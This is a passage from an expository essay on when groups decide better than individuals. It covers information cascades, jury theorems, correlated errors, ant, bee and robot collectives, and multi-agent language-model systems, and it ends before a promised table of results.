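Now suppose that the first two people both adopted the crop, but the third person's evidence is against it. The first adoption is 1.5 times as likely if the crop is good as if it is bad (60% against 40%). The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After seeing the first person adopt, the second would adopt 80% of the time if the crop is good and 70% if it is bad, a ratio of 1.14. The third person's own evidence has a ratio of 0.67, since it points the other way. Multiplying the three gives the odds that the crop is good:

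1.5 × 1.14 × 0.67 = 1.14.

That is a 53% chance, so the third person should adopt the crop in spite of their own evidence.

The fourth person can work out that the third would have adopted the crop either way, so they learn nothing from the third adoption. They are in the same position as the third person and should also copy. The same is true of everyone after them, so a thousand adoptions in a row contain no more evidence than the first two.

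If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. This happens to 24% of pairs, so fewer than one group in a thousand gets past ten people without a cascade. When each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade is the correct one approaches

p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

When each person's own evidence is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a group whose members copy earlier choices settles on the right answer 63% of the time, hardly better than one person deciding alone. If 101 people with the same quality of evidence voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It says that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes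 almost certain to be right as their number grows.

The coin toss makes little difference to the comparison. If people with balanced evidence always followed their own evidence instead, the cascade would be right 69% of the time.

Everyone in the model reasons carefully, and correct reasoning leads the third person to copy. Low intelligence therefore can't be the cause of the failure, and better reasoning wouldn't prevent it. The evidence disappears because a choice reveals so little of what the person making it knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the model with one in which people can see all the earlier evidence. In that version, a long enough run of contrary evidence makes people switch.

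Copying also benefits the person who does it. After two adoptions, the third person will be right 63% of the time by copying and 60% by following their own evidence. Staying independent would lower their own accuracy by three percentage points and help only the people who choose later. The members' interests conflict to that extent, although none of them gains from another's mistake.

Hiding early choices could recover much of the lost evidence. If the first 21 people had to choose without seeing one another's choices, and everyone after them followed the majority, the followers would be right about 83% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest something similar, with the early choices kept hidden for a while.

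### What breaks a cascade

A cascade depends on the evidence of one or two people at the start, so a small amount of new evidence can end it. Unlike a scent trail, it doesn't get stronger as more members follow it.

A single public report can end a cascade, even if it is only as reliable as one person's private evidence. Suppose a report comes out against the crop after a million people have adopted it. The next person will adopt the crop if their own evidence is favourable and reject it if not, so choices again reveal what people privately know. With private evidence that is right 75% of the time, the cascade in progress at the thousandth person is correct 81% of the time. With an average of one public report per thousand people, this rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%.

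A person with better evidence than the others can also break a cascade, but only if they decide late. If the best-informed person goes first, the second person defers to them, and the whole group relies on one person's evidence. The later members would be better off if the first person were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second person would then use their own evidence. Groups that let their most senior member speak first may be losing the other members' evidence in this way.

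Cascades are harder to identify outside a model. In *Chapter Three, Part III*, Surowiecki's example is the American craze for wooden plank roads before the Civil War. The first ones did well, and within a decade New York alone had 352 plank-road companies. Their promoter had promised a road would last eight years, but most lasted about four, and the business collapsed. But this may not have been a cascade. A plank road looks fine until it rots, so investors may have shared the same misleading evidence rather than ignored good evidence of their own.

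Tonsillectomy is a better candidate for a cascade. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, the rate of tonsillectomy was half the national rate in some regions and three times the national rate in others, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. Separate cascades could produce this pattern, with doctors in each region copying the colleagues they saw.

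### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported a test of the model. Six people took turns guessing which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Each had private evidence that was right two thirds of the time and knew the earlier guesses. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues calculate in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the 45 rounds, and formed but broke in another 27%. People whose evidence contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

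A cascade has little time to break in six decisions, so Goeree and colleagues ran the test with 20 or 40 people. In each round, the researchers chose one of two urns at random. Each person privately saw the colour of one ball from that urn and then guessed which urn it was. Every guess appeared on everyone's screen. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents.

According to the model, a cascade should form early and last for the rest of the round. Only 25 of the 322 rounds followed this pattern. In all the others, at least one cascade formed and then broke, usually after a few guesses, and in most rounds this happened several times. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, while a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Most wrong cascades therefore formed again in the same direction, but the errors tended to disappear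 over time.

The people who broke cascades were often making a mistake by the model's standards, since copying gave them a better chance of winning the dollar. But 84% of them had evidence against the cascade, so the others could learn from their guesses. A group can evidently benefit when its members trust their own evidence more than they should. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did.

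### Ants choosing between two nests

Some animals copy too. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an experiment with sage grouse in which more females entered an unattractive male's territory after researchers put a stuffed female there. Sticklebacks, which are small fish, are more cautious. Science News describes an experiment in which groups of them ignored a single model fish moving towards one corner of a tank, but were more likely to choose that corner when two models went there. Ashley Ward, one of the researchers, reasons that if one fish makes a stupid choice 1 time in 20, two will make the same one only 1 time in 400. This is true only if the two fish choose separately, because if the second follows the first, the chance that both make it is still 1 in 20.

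Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* have a more elaborate safeguard. When a colony needs a new home, scouts look for cavities and judge them, preferring dark ones. A scout that likes a site leads one nestmate there, and the nestmate inspects it before deciding whether to recruit another. Once the number of ants at a site reaches a threshold, called a quorum, they start carrying the rest of the colony in. In a related species, carrying is about three times as fast as leading, but the carried ants cannot judge the site beforehand.

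Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, compared colonies with single ants. They offered each a choice between a dark nest and a brighter one, and varied the brighter nest's brightness to make the choice harder or easier. When the nests were similar, colonies were more likely than single ants to choose the better, darker one. When the difference was large, single ants did better. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that in the easiest tests, single ants chose the darker nest 90% of the time and colonies only 80%.

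A single ant usually visits both nests, so she can easily tell if one is obviously brighter. In a colony, most ants see only one. If several scouts find the bright nest early, they can reach a quorum there before others have gathered support for the dark one. Takao Sasaki, who led the study, told Yong that these ants "will have no information at all" about the better nest. The team's mathematical model shows how the same feedback could add up many small differences in judgement when the nests are similar, but amplify an early accident when they are not.

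Each recruit judges the site for herself before recruiting others, so this isn't quite an information cascade. But she has nothing to compare the site with, and the ants still go wrong. Their failure is evidence against the idea that independent judgement is enough.

The colony's errors are also more serious in the easy tests, where a wrong choice means picking a brightly lit nest over a dark one. Choosing the wrong nest hardly matters when the two are almost equally dark.

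However, a colony avoids some other errors because each ant sees few options. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites earlier experiments in which too many options, or an irrelevant inferior one, disrupted the choices of single ants but not of colonies. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, studied how a colony can evaluate options in parallel, with each ant assessing only a few of them. A colony is therefore somewhat less accurate than a single ant on easy choices between two nests, but copes better when there are many.

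### Honeybees that check for themselves

A swarm of honeybees also has to find a home, and its members influence one another heavily. When a colony divides, the old queen leaves with about two thirds of the workers, and they hang in a cluster while several hundred scouts search for a site. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and does a waggle dance that shows the others where it is, and she dances longer for a better site. Other scouts follow her directions, but they inspect the site themselves before dancing for it. The swarm moves once enough scouts have gathered at one site, and it usually chooses the best available.

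List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a computer model to find out which parts of this process matter. It has 200 scouts and five sites, with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. In each period, the chance that a scout who isn't dancing will find site j and start to dance for it is

(1 − λ)π + λf,

where π is her chance of finding the site without help, set at 5%, and f is the share of scouts now dancing for it. The weight λ sets how much the dances influence her. If λ is 0 she ignores them, and if it is 1 she depends on them completely. She then dances for a number of periods roughly equal to the site's quality, with a random error in her judgement.

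The dances greatly amplify small differences in quality. Without recruitment, the number of dancers for each site is proportional to its quality, so the two best sites would average about 37 and 33 dancers. With recruitment, longer dances for the best site bring more scouts to it, who also dance longer and bring in still more.

The averages in the table are rough calculations from the model's rules for accurate scouts. The other columns show List and colleagues' results from 250 runs of each version. They counted a clear win if a site had more than twice as many dancers as any other and over 20% of all scouts were dancing. The inaccurate scouts often misjudged a site's quality by a factor of two or three.

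| Weight of the dances (λ) | Average dancers, best and second-best site | Clear wins for the best site, accurate scouts | Clear wins for the best site, inaccurate scouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 145 and 20 | 246 of 250 | 199 of 250 |
| 0.5 | about 90 and 45 | 104 of 250 | 94 of 250 |
| 0.2 | about 50 and 40 | 11 of 250 | 7 of 250 |

With strong recruitment, the best site won clearly in about 80% of runs even when scouts were very inaccurate. The second-best site won clearly in only 2%, and the remaining runs had no clear winner.

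When the researchers removed recruitment by setting λ to 0, the scouts spread their dances over several sites and never agreed. A swarm can't split up among five homes, so this would be a serious failure even if every scout judged well. When λ is set to 1, scouts visit only sites that others are already dancing for, so nobody discovers a new one.

The researchers next kept recruitment strong but had scouts join dances without inspecting the site. Scouts danced for the same time on average, whatever the site's quality. The swarm still reached agreement, but it settled on a site by chance. In one run, after a little early dancing for several sites, support surged for the second-worst. This is much like a cascade, since the number of dancers no longer indicates the quality of the site. When List and colleagues varied the share of scouts that inspected, the best site won consistently as long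 as that share was not too low.

These results come from simulated bees, and nobody has made real scouts dance for sites they haven't seen. The model assumes that all the scouts want the same thing in a home, which is reasonable for bees but less so for people choosing a restaurant. Its results agree with field experiments in which swarms usually found the best of several boxes.

Real swarms have another protection that the model leaves out. According to Science News, a scout returns to her site several times but dances less after each trip, until she stops. Support for a site therefore fades unless new scouts inspect it and approve. Still, Thomas Seeley, the biologist among the model's three creators, once saw a wild swarm make a poor choice. Scouts were gathering support for a mediocre site when one of them found a much better hollow in an old tree. She "danced like fury", but the swarm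 was already too close to a decision. Black garden ants stayed with the weaker sugar for a similar reason.

### How much independence a group needs

When the scouts were accurate, more influence among the bees made the swarm's choice more accurate as well as more united. The best site had the most dancers at the end of 176 of the 250 runs when λ was 0.2, and at the end of all 250 when λ was 0.8. This is a counterexample to Surowiecki's broadest claim, that the more influence a group's members have on one another, the less likely its decisions are to be wise.

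Surowiecki grants in *Chapter Three, Part IV* that imitation works much of the time. In *Chapter Three, Part V*, he says the basic trouble with cascades is that people choose one after another instead of all at once. But choosing in sequence causes harm when later members add no evidence of their own. Bees also dance one after another, and they usually choose well.

A narrower version of his claim holds. Members can safely influence one another about which options to examine, as long as each judges those options for herself. *Independence and interdependence: lessons from the hive* presents this as a general principle for a large class of group decisions, and applies it to courts, legislatures and company research. But independent judgment isn't sufficient. *Temnothorax* recruits judge nests for themselves, yet a colony can still commit to a poor nest before enough ants have found the better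 one. A group also has to wait long enough for late evidence to count, and waiting can harm a colony without a home.

The same principle could apply to medical second opinions. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient might be better off not telling the second doctor what the first one concluded. The patient could still share the first doctor's test results, which would help the second decide what to investigate.

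## What adding more members can and cannot improve

A group gets more accurate as it grows only if its members' mistakes tend to cancel out. They may not cancel out if members copy one another. Even members who never see one another's choices can make the same mistakes, because they often rely on the same misleading evidence.

### The case for numbers

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument that larger groups decide better. It applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote and every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others.

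The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. If each member is right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large group is nearly always close to 60%. The majority is wrong only when chance pushes that share below half, which happens about 25% of the time with 11 members and almost never with 1,001. Even if each member is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding members makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time.

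The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independent votes. Jurors who can't influence one another have still heard the same witnesses and may share the same assumptions. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

One possible repair is to apply the theorem separately to each set of evidence a jury might hear. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent. But when witnesses lie convincingly, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

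A very large group is right when its typical member is more likely to be right than wrong, and wrong when the reverse is true. If the typical member is more likely to be wrong in a tenth of all cases, no number of members will make the group right more than 90% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, but defends the weaker one that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

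### What correlated members are worth

Correlated errors are mistakes that members tend to make together, so that they don't cancel out. A group's effective number is how many fully independent members would be as accurate. If N members average their estimates, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the effective number is

N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

If each member's error has variance s², the average of M independent estimates has variance s²/M. If the errors of N members instead have correlation r between each pair, the covariances add to the variance of the average, which becomes s²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. The effective number of members is the value of M that makes the two variances equal, M = N/[1 + (N − 1)r].

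| Members | Effective number at r = 0.01 | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between members, r, is 0.1, the first ten members are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the next 990 add the equivalent of fewer than five more. The effective number of independent members never exceeds 1/r, which here is ten, no matter how many join.

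Suppose people guess the weight of an ox and each is typically wrong by 50 pounds. The average of 1,000 independent guesses would typically be wrong by 1.6 pounds. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the average would typically be wrong by nearly 16 pounds, and using a million guesses would hardly improve it. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would cut the error with 1,000 guesses to about 5 pounds.

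*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies this kind of limit for information in general. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies the formula to committees of problem solvers, whether people or programs.

The formula is less reliable for majority votes, because two groups with the same individual accuracy and correlation can perform very differently. In one group, each member is right 60% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, because a shared influence moves everyone's chance of being right up or down from case to case, typically by about 15 percentage points. If the group is very large, its majority vote is right about 74% of the time. This agrees with an effective number of 10, since a majority vote would be right 73% of the time with 9 independent members and 75% with 11.

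In another group, everyone copies a single source in one case out of ten and judges independently in the rest. The correlation between pairs is still 0.1, but if the group is very large, its majority vote would be right about 96% of the time, because it is wrong only when everyone copies the source and the source is wrong. A designer who measured only that correlation couldn't tell these groups apart.

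The accuracy of a large group's majority vote depends on how often a shared cause makes most members wrong. Aksu proves that shared causes leave an error that no amount of voting can remove if and only if they can push the members' accuracy below chance. Committees of AI agents can have the same problem, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

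### Why a small group can decide best

Extra members can also make a group's decisions worse. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals choosing between two options, such as two places to feed, by majority vote. Each animal relies on one of two cues. The animals sample the first cue separately, so their errors on it are independent. The second cue is the same for all of them, like a landmark that everyone can see.

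Suppose each animal uses its private cue 75% of the time, and that this cue is right 60% of the time. Otherwise it follows a shared cue that is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. In a very large group, 45% of the animals will follow a correct private cue, 30% a wrong private cue and 25% the shared cue. When the shared cue is right, 70% of the group votes correctly. When it is wrong, only 45% does, so the group makes the wrong choice. The shared cue therefore determines every decision, although only a quarter of the animals use it.

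With these settings, one animal alone would be right 58% of the time. A group of 5 would be right 62% of the time and a group of 17 about 65%, the highest for any group size. Accuracy would fall back to 58% for a group of 101 and to about 50%, no better than chance, for a group of 1,001.

The small group does better because of chance. When the shared cue is wrong, 17 animals still reach the right decision about a third of the time, because more of them than usual happen to have good private information. That almost never happens among 1,001. When the shared cue is right, chance leads the small group to the wrong decision only 4% of the time, because each animal's 70% chance of being right is much further from half than the 45% chance it has when the cue is wrong.

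In this model, accuracy is certain to keep rising towards 100% as the group grows only if more than half the group can be expected to have correct private information. Kao and Couzin calculated that, if every combination of cue reliabilities is equally likely, this happens half the time for animals that always use the more reliable cue, 18% of the time for animals that use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and never for animals that choose cues at random.

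Their second model has one cue, such as an odour in water, that turbulence sometimes makes less reliable for every animal at once. Very large groups approached perfect accuracy in a third of this model's environments, and in under 8% of environments when the researchers combined the two models. But small groups rarely did best in the second model, where the best size was usually either one animal or as many as possible.

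These percentages describe the range of settings in the models, not the results of an experiment, and nobody knows how often animals meet each setting. The models also treat all votes equally. If a group knew which cue its members shared, it could give that cue less weight, and a large group would then do well again. Kao and Couzin know of no evidence that animals can tell which cue they share, but a person designing a group might be able to.

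*Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* considers another option, dividing a large group into subgroups that decide first. This discards information, which reduces the group's effective size and can make it more accurate when a shared cue dominates. In the example above, 99 animals would be right 58% of the time if they voted together, and 60% of the time if they voted in nine subgroups of 11 and the majority of subgroups decided.

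Independent members can cause a different problem if their decisions change what they are judging. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models a population that votes on whether to move a policy up or down, experiences the result and votes again. A slight error in the policy might make each voter 51% likely to want it raised. A majority vote among 101 people would then raise it 58% of the time, and one among 10,001 people would raise it 98% of the time. The larger group detects the error more reliably, but it makes a full-sized correction for a tiny error and overshoots. In one comparison, a disturbance died away with 51 voters, but with 249 the policy swung back and forth indefinitely.

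Averaging how much change each voter wants would avoid this, because adding voters would make the average more precise but not larger. Longer gaps between votes also steadied McCaul's model. So did passing the votes up through layers of small groups, though too many layers made the model slow to respond.

### Ants and people with the same load

Few tasks can be given to both a single animal and a large group. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, found one that suits both ants and people. The task is to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns. The obvious move, pushing the long end of the T through the first slit, doesn't work.

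The ants were longhorn crazy ants, *Paratrechina longicornis*, which are about 3 millimetres long and often carry large food items together. Their load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second slit. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) tested single ants, groups of about 7 and groups of about 80. It also tested single people, groups of six to nine and groups of 26, in a maze scaled to fit them. Some human groups wore masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so that they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants did.

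Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, a blog post about the study, gives approximate success rates.

| Solvers | Success |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half eventually succeeded |
| About 80 ants | All eventually succeeded |
| One person | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people who couldn't talk | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

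The rates for ants and people use different limits, so they can be used to compare group sizes within a species but not to compare the two species. People did better on average, although the best ant groups beat the slowest human groups. Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that a single person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants.

No ant understands the puzzle. When an ant takes hold of the load, she pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, whichever way the load is moving. After that, she tends to pull in the direction it is already going. Simulated ants with these rules performed much like real ones.

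With only a few ants, the load wobbles at random and gets stuck in dead ends. With 80, one ant's pull makes little difference, so the load keeps going the same way for longer, and when it meets a wall it slides along until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory. The direction is stored in the group's shared pull, not in any single ant, and is lost when most of the ants stop pulling the same way.

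An ant that always slides along a wall can end up circling, as can a person who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze. The ants sometimes drift away from the wall and hit it again somewhere else, which breaks the cycle.

Persistence also makes a group harder to redirect. In simulations described in *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023), groups of intermediate size responded most to an ant with fresh information. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* reports an experiment in which a small robot acted as that ant by nudging a load towards the nest. The real ants' response also peaked at a particular group size. Eighty ants may therefore be better than seven at sliding a load along a wall, but worse at following an ant that knows the way out.

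In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman explains that collective motion helps ants roll a load over rocks, but on its own would leave them stuck in dead ends. To get out, the group relies on individual ants that can navigate.

When people couldn't talk, a few of them began to pull, the majority among those few set the direction, and everyone else soon joined in. These groups tended to choose the most obvious move, which in this puzzle was usually wrong. The researchers suspect that people gave up their own ideas for the one they expected others to choose. Groups that could talk discussed each move, but the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they performed about as well as their average member. They evidently didn't identify and follow their best solver.

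Feinerman attributes the ants' success to family ties, since nestmates are sisters with common interests. But the people in each group also wanted the same thing. The way the ants' pulls combine seems a better explanation, because the simulated ants have no relatives and still do better in large groups. The result may also depend on the puzzle. The persistence that helped the ants here might be a disadvantage in a maze where they had to back a long way out of a corner.

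### Robots that anchor a swarm

A larger group has more members that can break. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, questioned the common assumption that robot swarms are reliable because they contain many robots. A swarm with broken robots is a good test of whether having more members makes a group reliable, although it doesn't meet the definition of a collective failure, which requires every member to be working normally.

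Ten small wheeled robots had to travel together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it or other robots blocked it, but not which direction the beacon was in. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, which was enough to make the swarm drift towards the beacon. This method worked only with five or more robots.

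A completely dead robot did little harm, because the others steered round it like any obstacle. A robot with failed motors but working signals was much worse, because the others still treated it as part of the swarm and were held back by trying to stay close to it. The swarm needed an average of 387 seconds to get clear of one dead robot and 879 seconds to get clear of one with failed motors. When two robots had failed motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs.

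A larger swarm takes longer to escape because it is wider and moves more slowly. The width grows with the square root of the number of robots, and the speed falls by the same factor, so the escape time is proportional to the number of robots. Bjerknes and Winfield put the escape time at 87.9 seconds per robot.

Other robots can fail during the escape. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, about 3% of a swarm of 10 will fail during one escape, 6% of a swarm of 20 and 11% of a swarm of 40. The researchers assumed that a swarm can cope if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. In their model, a swarm of 20 has about a 90% chance of continuing to work, and a swarm of 40 has only a 50% chance. If the robots ran for 24 hours on average, a swarm of about 70 could have a 90% chance.

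The decline with size is a projection, since all the trials used ten robots. The model also assumes that every failure is an anchoring failure and that the 10% limit applies to swarms of any size. But the trials do show that spare robots don't necessarily protect a swarm, because a broken robot can do more harm than a missing one.

Bjerknes and Winfield suggest giving robots something like an immune system, so they can recognise failed neighbours and limit their influence. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes repairing robots before they fail. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for them to fail.

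### What one failed arrangement proves

An ant mill proves that ants following their normal rules can fail together in one arrangement, but it doesn't limit what simple agents can do in other arrangements. On most days, the same ants feed their colony by following scent without getting stuck in a loop.

The effective number limits only groups that average their members' estimates at a given correlation. A general limit would need an argument that covers every arrangement. A designer can reduce the correlation, or have some members check the others' work instead of adding their own estimates.

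The mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and Aksu applies the same question to groups of problem solvers, calculating how much checking can help. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has three times the original odds, 4.5 to 1, which is an 82% chance of being right. A second checker of the same quality raises the chance to 93%. In the earlier example of a shared influence, even a huge majority of members who were each right 60% of the time reached only 74%.

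The checkers' mistakes must be independent, because a second checker that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. Checkers also reject some right answers, so the group has to produce more answers than it uses.

Brains are the most familiar counterexample to a general limit on what adding simple members can achieve. A human brain contains tens of billions of nerve cells. Each exchanges signals with other cells, and none of them understands what the person is thinking about. Single nerve cells are more complicated than this suggests, but no one would expect one to follow an argument as a person can.

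A brain shows that some arrangement of simple parts can be highly capable, but not how capability grows with the number of parts, because, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, there is no task on which to compare a single nerve cell with a brain. The number of cells alone can't explain a brain's capability either, since an elephant's brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a human one. Unlike ants on a trail, nerve cells also have long-distance connections, which strengthen or weaken with experience.

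The same rule can make heart muscle work or fail. A heart muscle cell fires when a neighbouring cell does, then can't fire again until it has recovered. In a normal beat, a small group of pacemaker cells starts an electrical wave that spreads through the muscle and makes it contract. The wave dies out because every cell it could reach next has just fired.

If the muscle contains a closed path, the wave may travel round it and return to its starting point. It can continue only if the cells there have had time to recover, which requires

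L > vT,

where L is the length of the path, v the speed of the wave and T the recovery time. At half a metre a second, with a recovery time of 0.3 seconds, the path must be longer than 15 centimetres, which is more than most hearts have room for. If disease slows the wave to a tenth of a metre a second, 3 centimetres is enough. Physiologists call this re-entry. It can make the heart beat much too fast, and if the wave breaks up into many, the muscle only quivers and pumps no blood. Damage often opens the path or slows the wave, but the cells going round the loop are still following their usual rule.

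A strong electric shock can stop the circulating wave by making nearly all the heart muscle fire at once. The wave then has no recovered cells to move into. When the cells recover, the pacemaker can start a normal beat.

Heart cells that have just carried a wave can't carry another until they recover, so a very short loop stops the wave. A scent trail has no recovery time, and a path that ants have just used attracts more ants, so even a very short loop holds them well.

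Ants could have a recovery time in the form of a rule to avoid any ground marked within, say, the last 15 seconds. That would prevent a mill as small as the one in Franks's trough, where a lap took 12 seconds. But to prevent a mill as large as Beebe's, they would have to avoid trails up to two hours old, which would stop them from following one another on an ordinary raid.

### What a milling group lacks

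Compared with these other groups, ants in a mill lack a record of the places they have already visited, a signal tied to their goal, and a way to reset. This list is inferred from different systems, and no experimenter has given milling ants these one at a time to see which would free them.

An ant can tell from scent that others have passed, but not that the same ants have passed many times without getting anywhere. The short-term memory of the ants carrying the T wouldn't help, because it holds only a direction of movement, and ants in a mill already keep moving persistently. The ants would need to remember places. For example, one ant might recognise a log she had passed an hour earlier, but even then she would know only that she should leave the loop, not where to go.

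An ant could use a signal tied to the goal to judge whether she is getting closer to it. Each longhorn ant that takes hold of a load first pulls towards the nest, so the group keeps getting new information about the nest's direction. Honeybee scouts also add new information when they inspect a site themselves. An ant in a mill can learn from the scent only where other ants have walked, and the scent is just as strong whether or not they are getting closer to the bivouac.

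A goal signal isn't always enough to get a group to its goal. Bjerknes and Winfield's robots had a beacon to head for, but a broken neighbour could still hold them back. Ants that pull a load straight towards the nest can pull it into a dead end.

A group that is already stuck needs a way to reset, and evaporation is too slow to provide one. Frost only partly reset Fabre's caterpillars because it left their silk in place. A shock to the heart works better because it clears the whole path at once, and the pacemaker can then start a normal wave from the right place. If someone wiped away all the scent in a mill, the ants would have nothing like a pacemaker, and the first to move could easily start another loop.

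## Whether teams of AI agents outperform single ones

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools over many steps. Unlike an ant in a mill, it can record where it has been, compare its progress with a stated goal and start again from scratch. Each agent is already far more capable than an ant, so the question is whether combining agents adds any ability.

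Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends partly on how much computing each does, and a team usually does more. Developers measure this in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites a 2025 research system from the AI company Anthropic in which one agent directed several others. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own test but used about 15 times as many tokens. A single agent might also have done better with 15 times as many tokens.

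### A million moves without an error

The most impressive result for teams comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to complete all of them without a mistake. In earlier tests that they cite, leading models working alone could manage five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

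Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. It never saw the long history of the game, which tends to confuse a model. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The odds between the two are pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, so the right answer wins with probability

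pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

The chance of getting s moves right in a row is this number raised to the power s.

An agent working alone that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 100 moves without an error. If agents instead vote on each move until one answer leads by three votes, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, that still leaves about one expected error and about a 34% chance of a perfect game. Requiring a lead of four makes the odds 99 times better and raises the chance of a perfect game to about 99%, with about one extra vote per move.

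These figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which was wrong on roughly one move in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

The method is affordable because the agents vote on single moves. If each agent instead produced 1,000 moves at a time and got each one right 99% of the time, nearly every answer would contain an error, and two agents would seldom agree. Reaching the same lead in votes would then cost about 23,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

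### What the method can't correct

As with Condorcet's juries, voting makes errors more likely when the voters are usually wrong. If 60% of the votes on one of the million moves went to the same wrong answer and the rest to the right one, the right answer would win 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is needed to win, and 16% of the time when a lead of four is needed. One such move can spoil the game, however reliable the voting is on the others.

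Meyerson and colleagues came close to this problem. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, and the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Many of these shared errors came with warning signs. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were often confused, and around one in ten of them was wrong. The system therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked the model again, which reduced the number of moves with two wrong votes.

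The other requirement is a task that someone can divide into small steps. Here Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program passed the position from each agent to the next. They acknowledge that a few lines of code can solve the whole puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one.

In much valuable work, finding the steps is the hard part. Votes are also difficult to count when there are many good answers, since two agents asked to design a bridge will hardly ever produce the same drawing. An early version of the system in which agents also voted on how to divide the task gave promising results on multiplying long numbers, but that task also has exact answers and a known method.

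The experiment is strong evidence that a good arrangement can get much more out of a weak model. Because all the agents were copies of one model, the experiment is weaker evidence about teams whose members have different skills.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, and covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, run with the same tools and about the same total number of tokens. The tasks included analysing companies' finances, making objects in the game Minecraft and repairing software.

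In the simplest teams, agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

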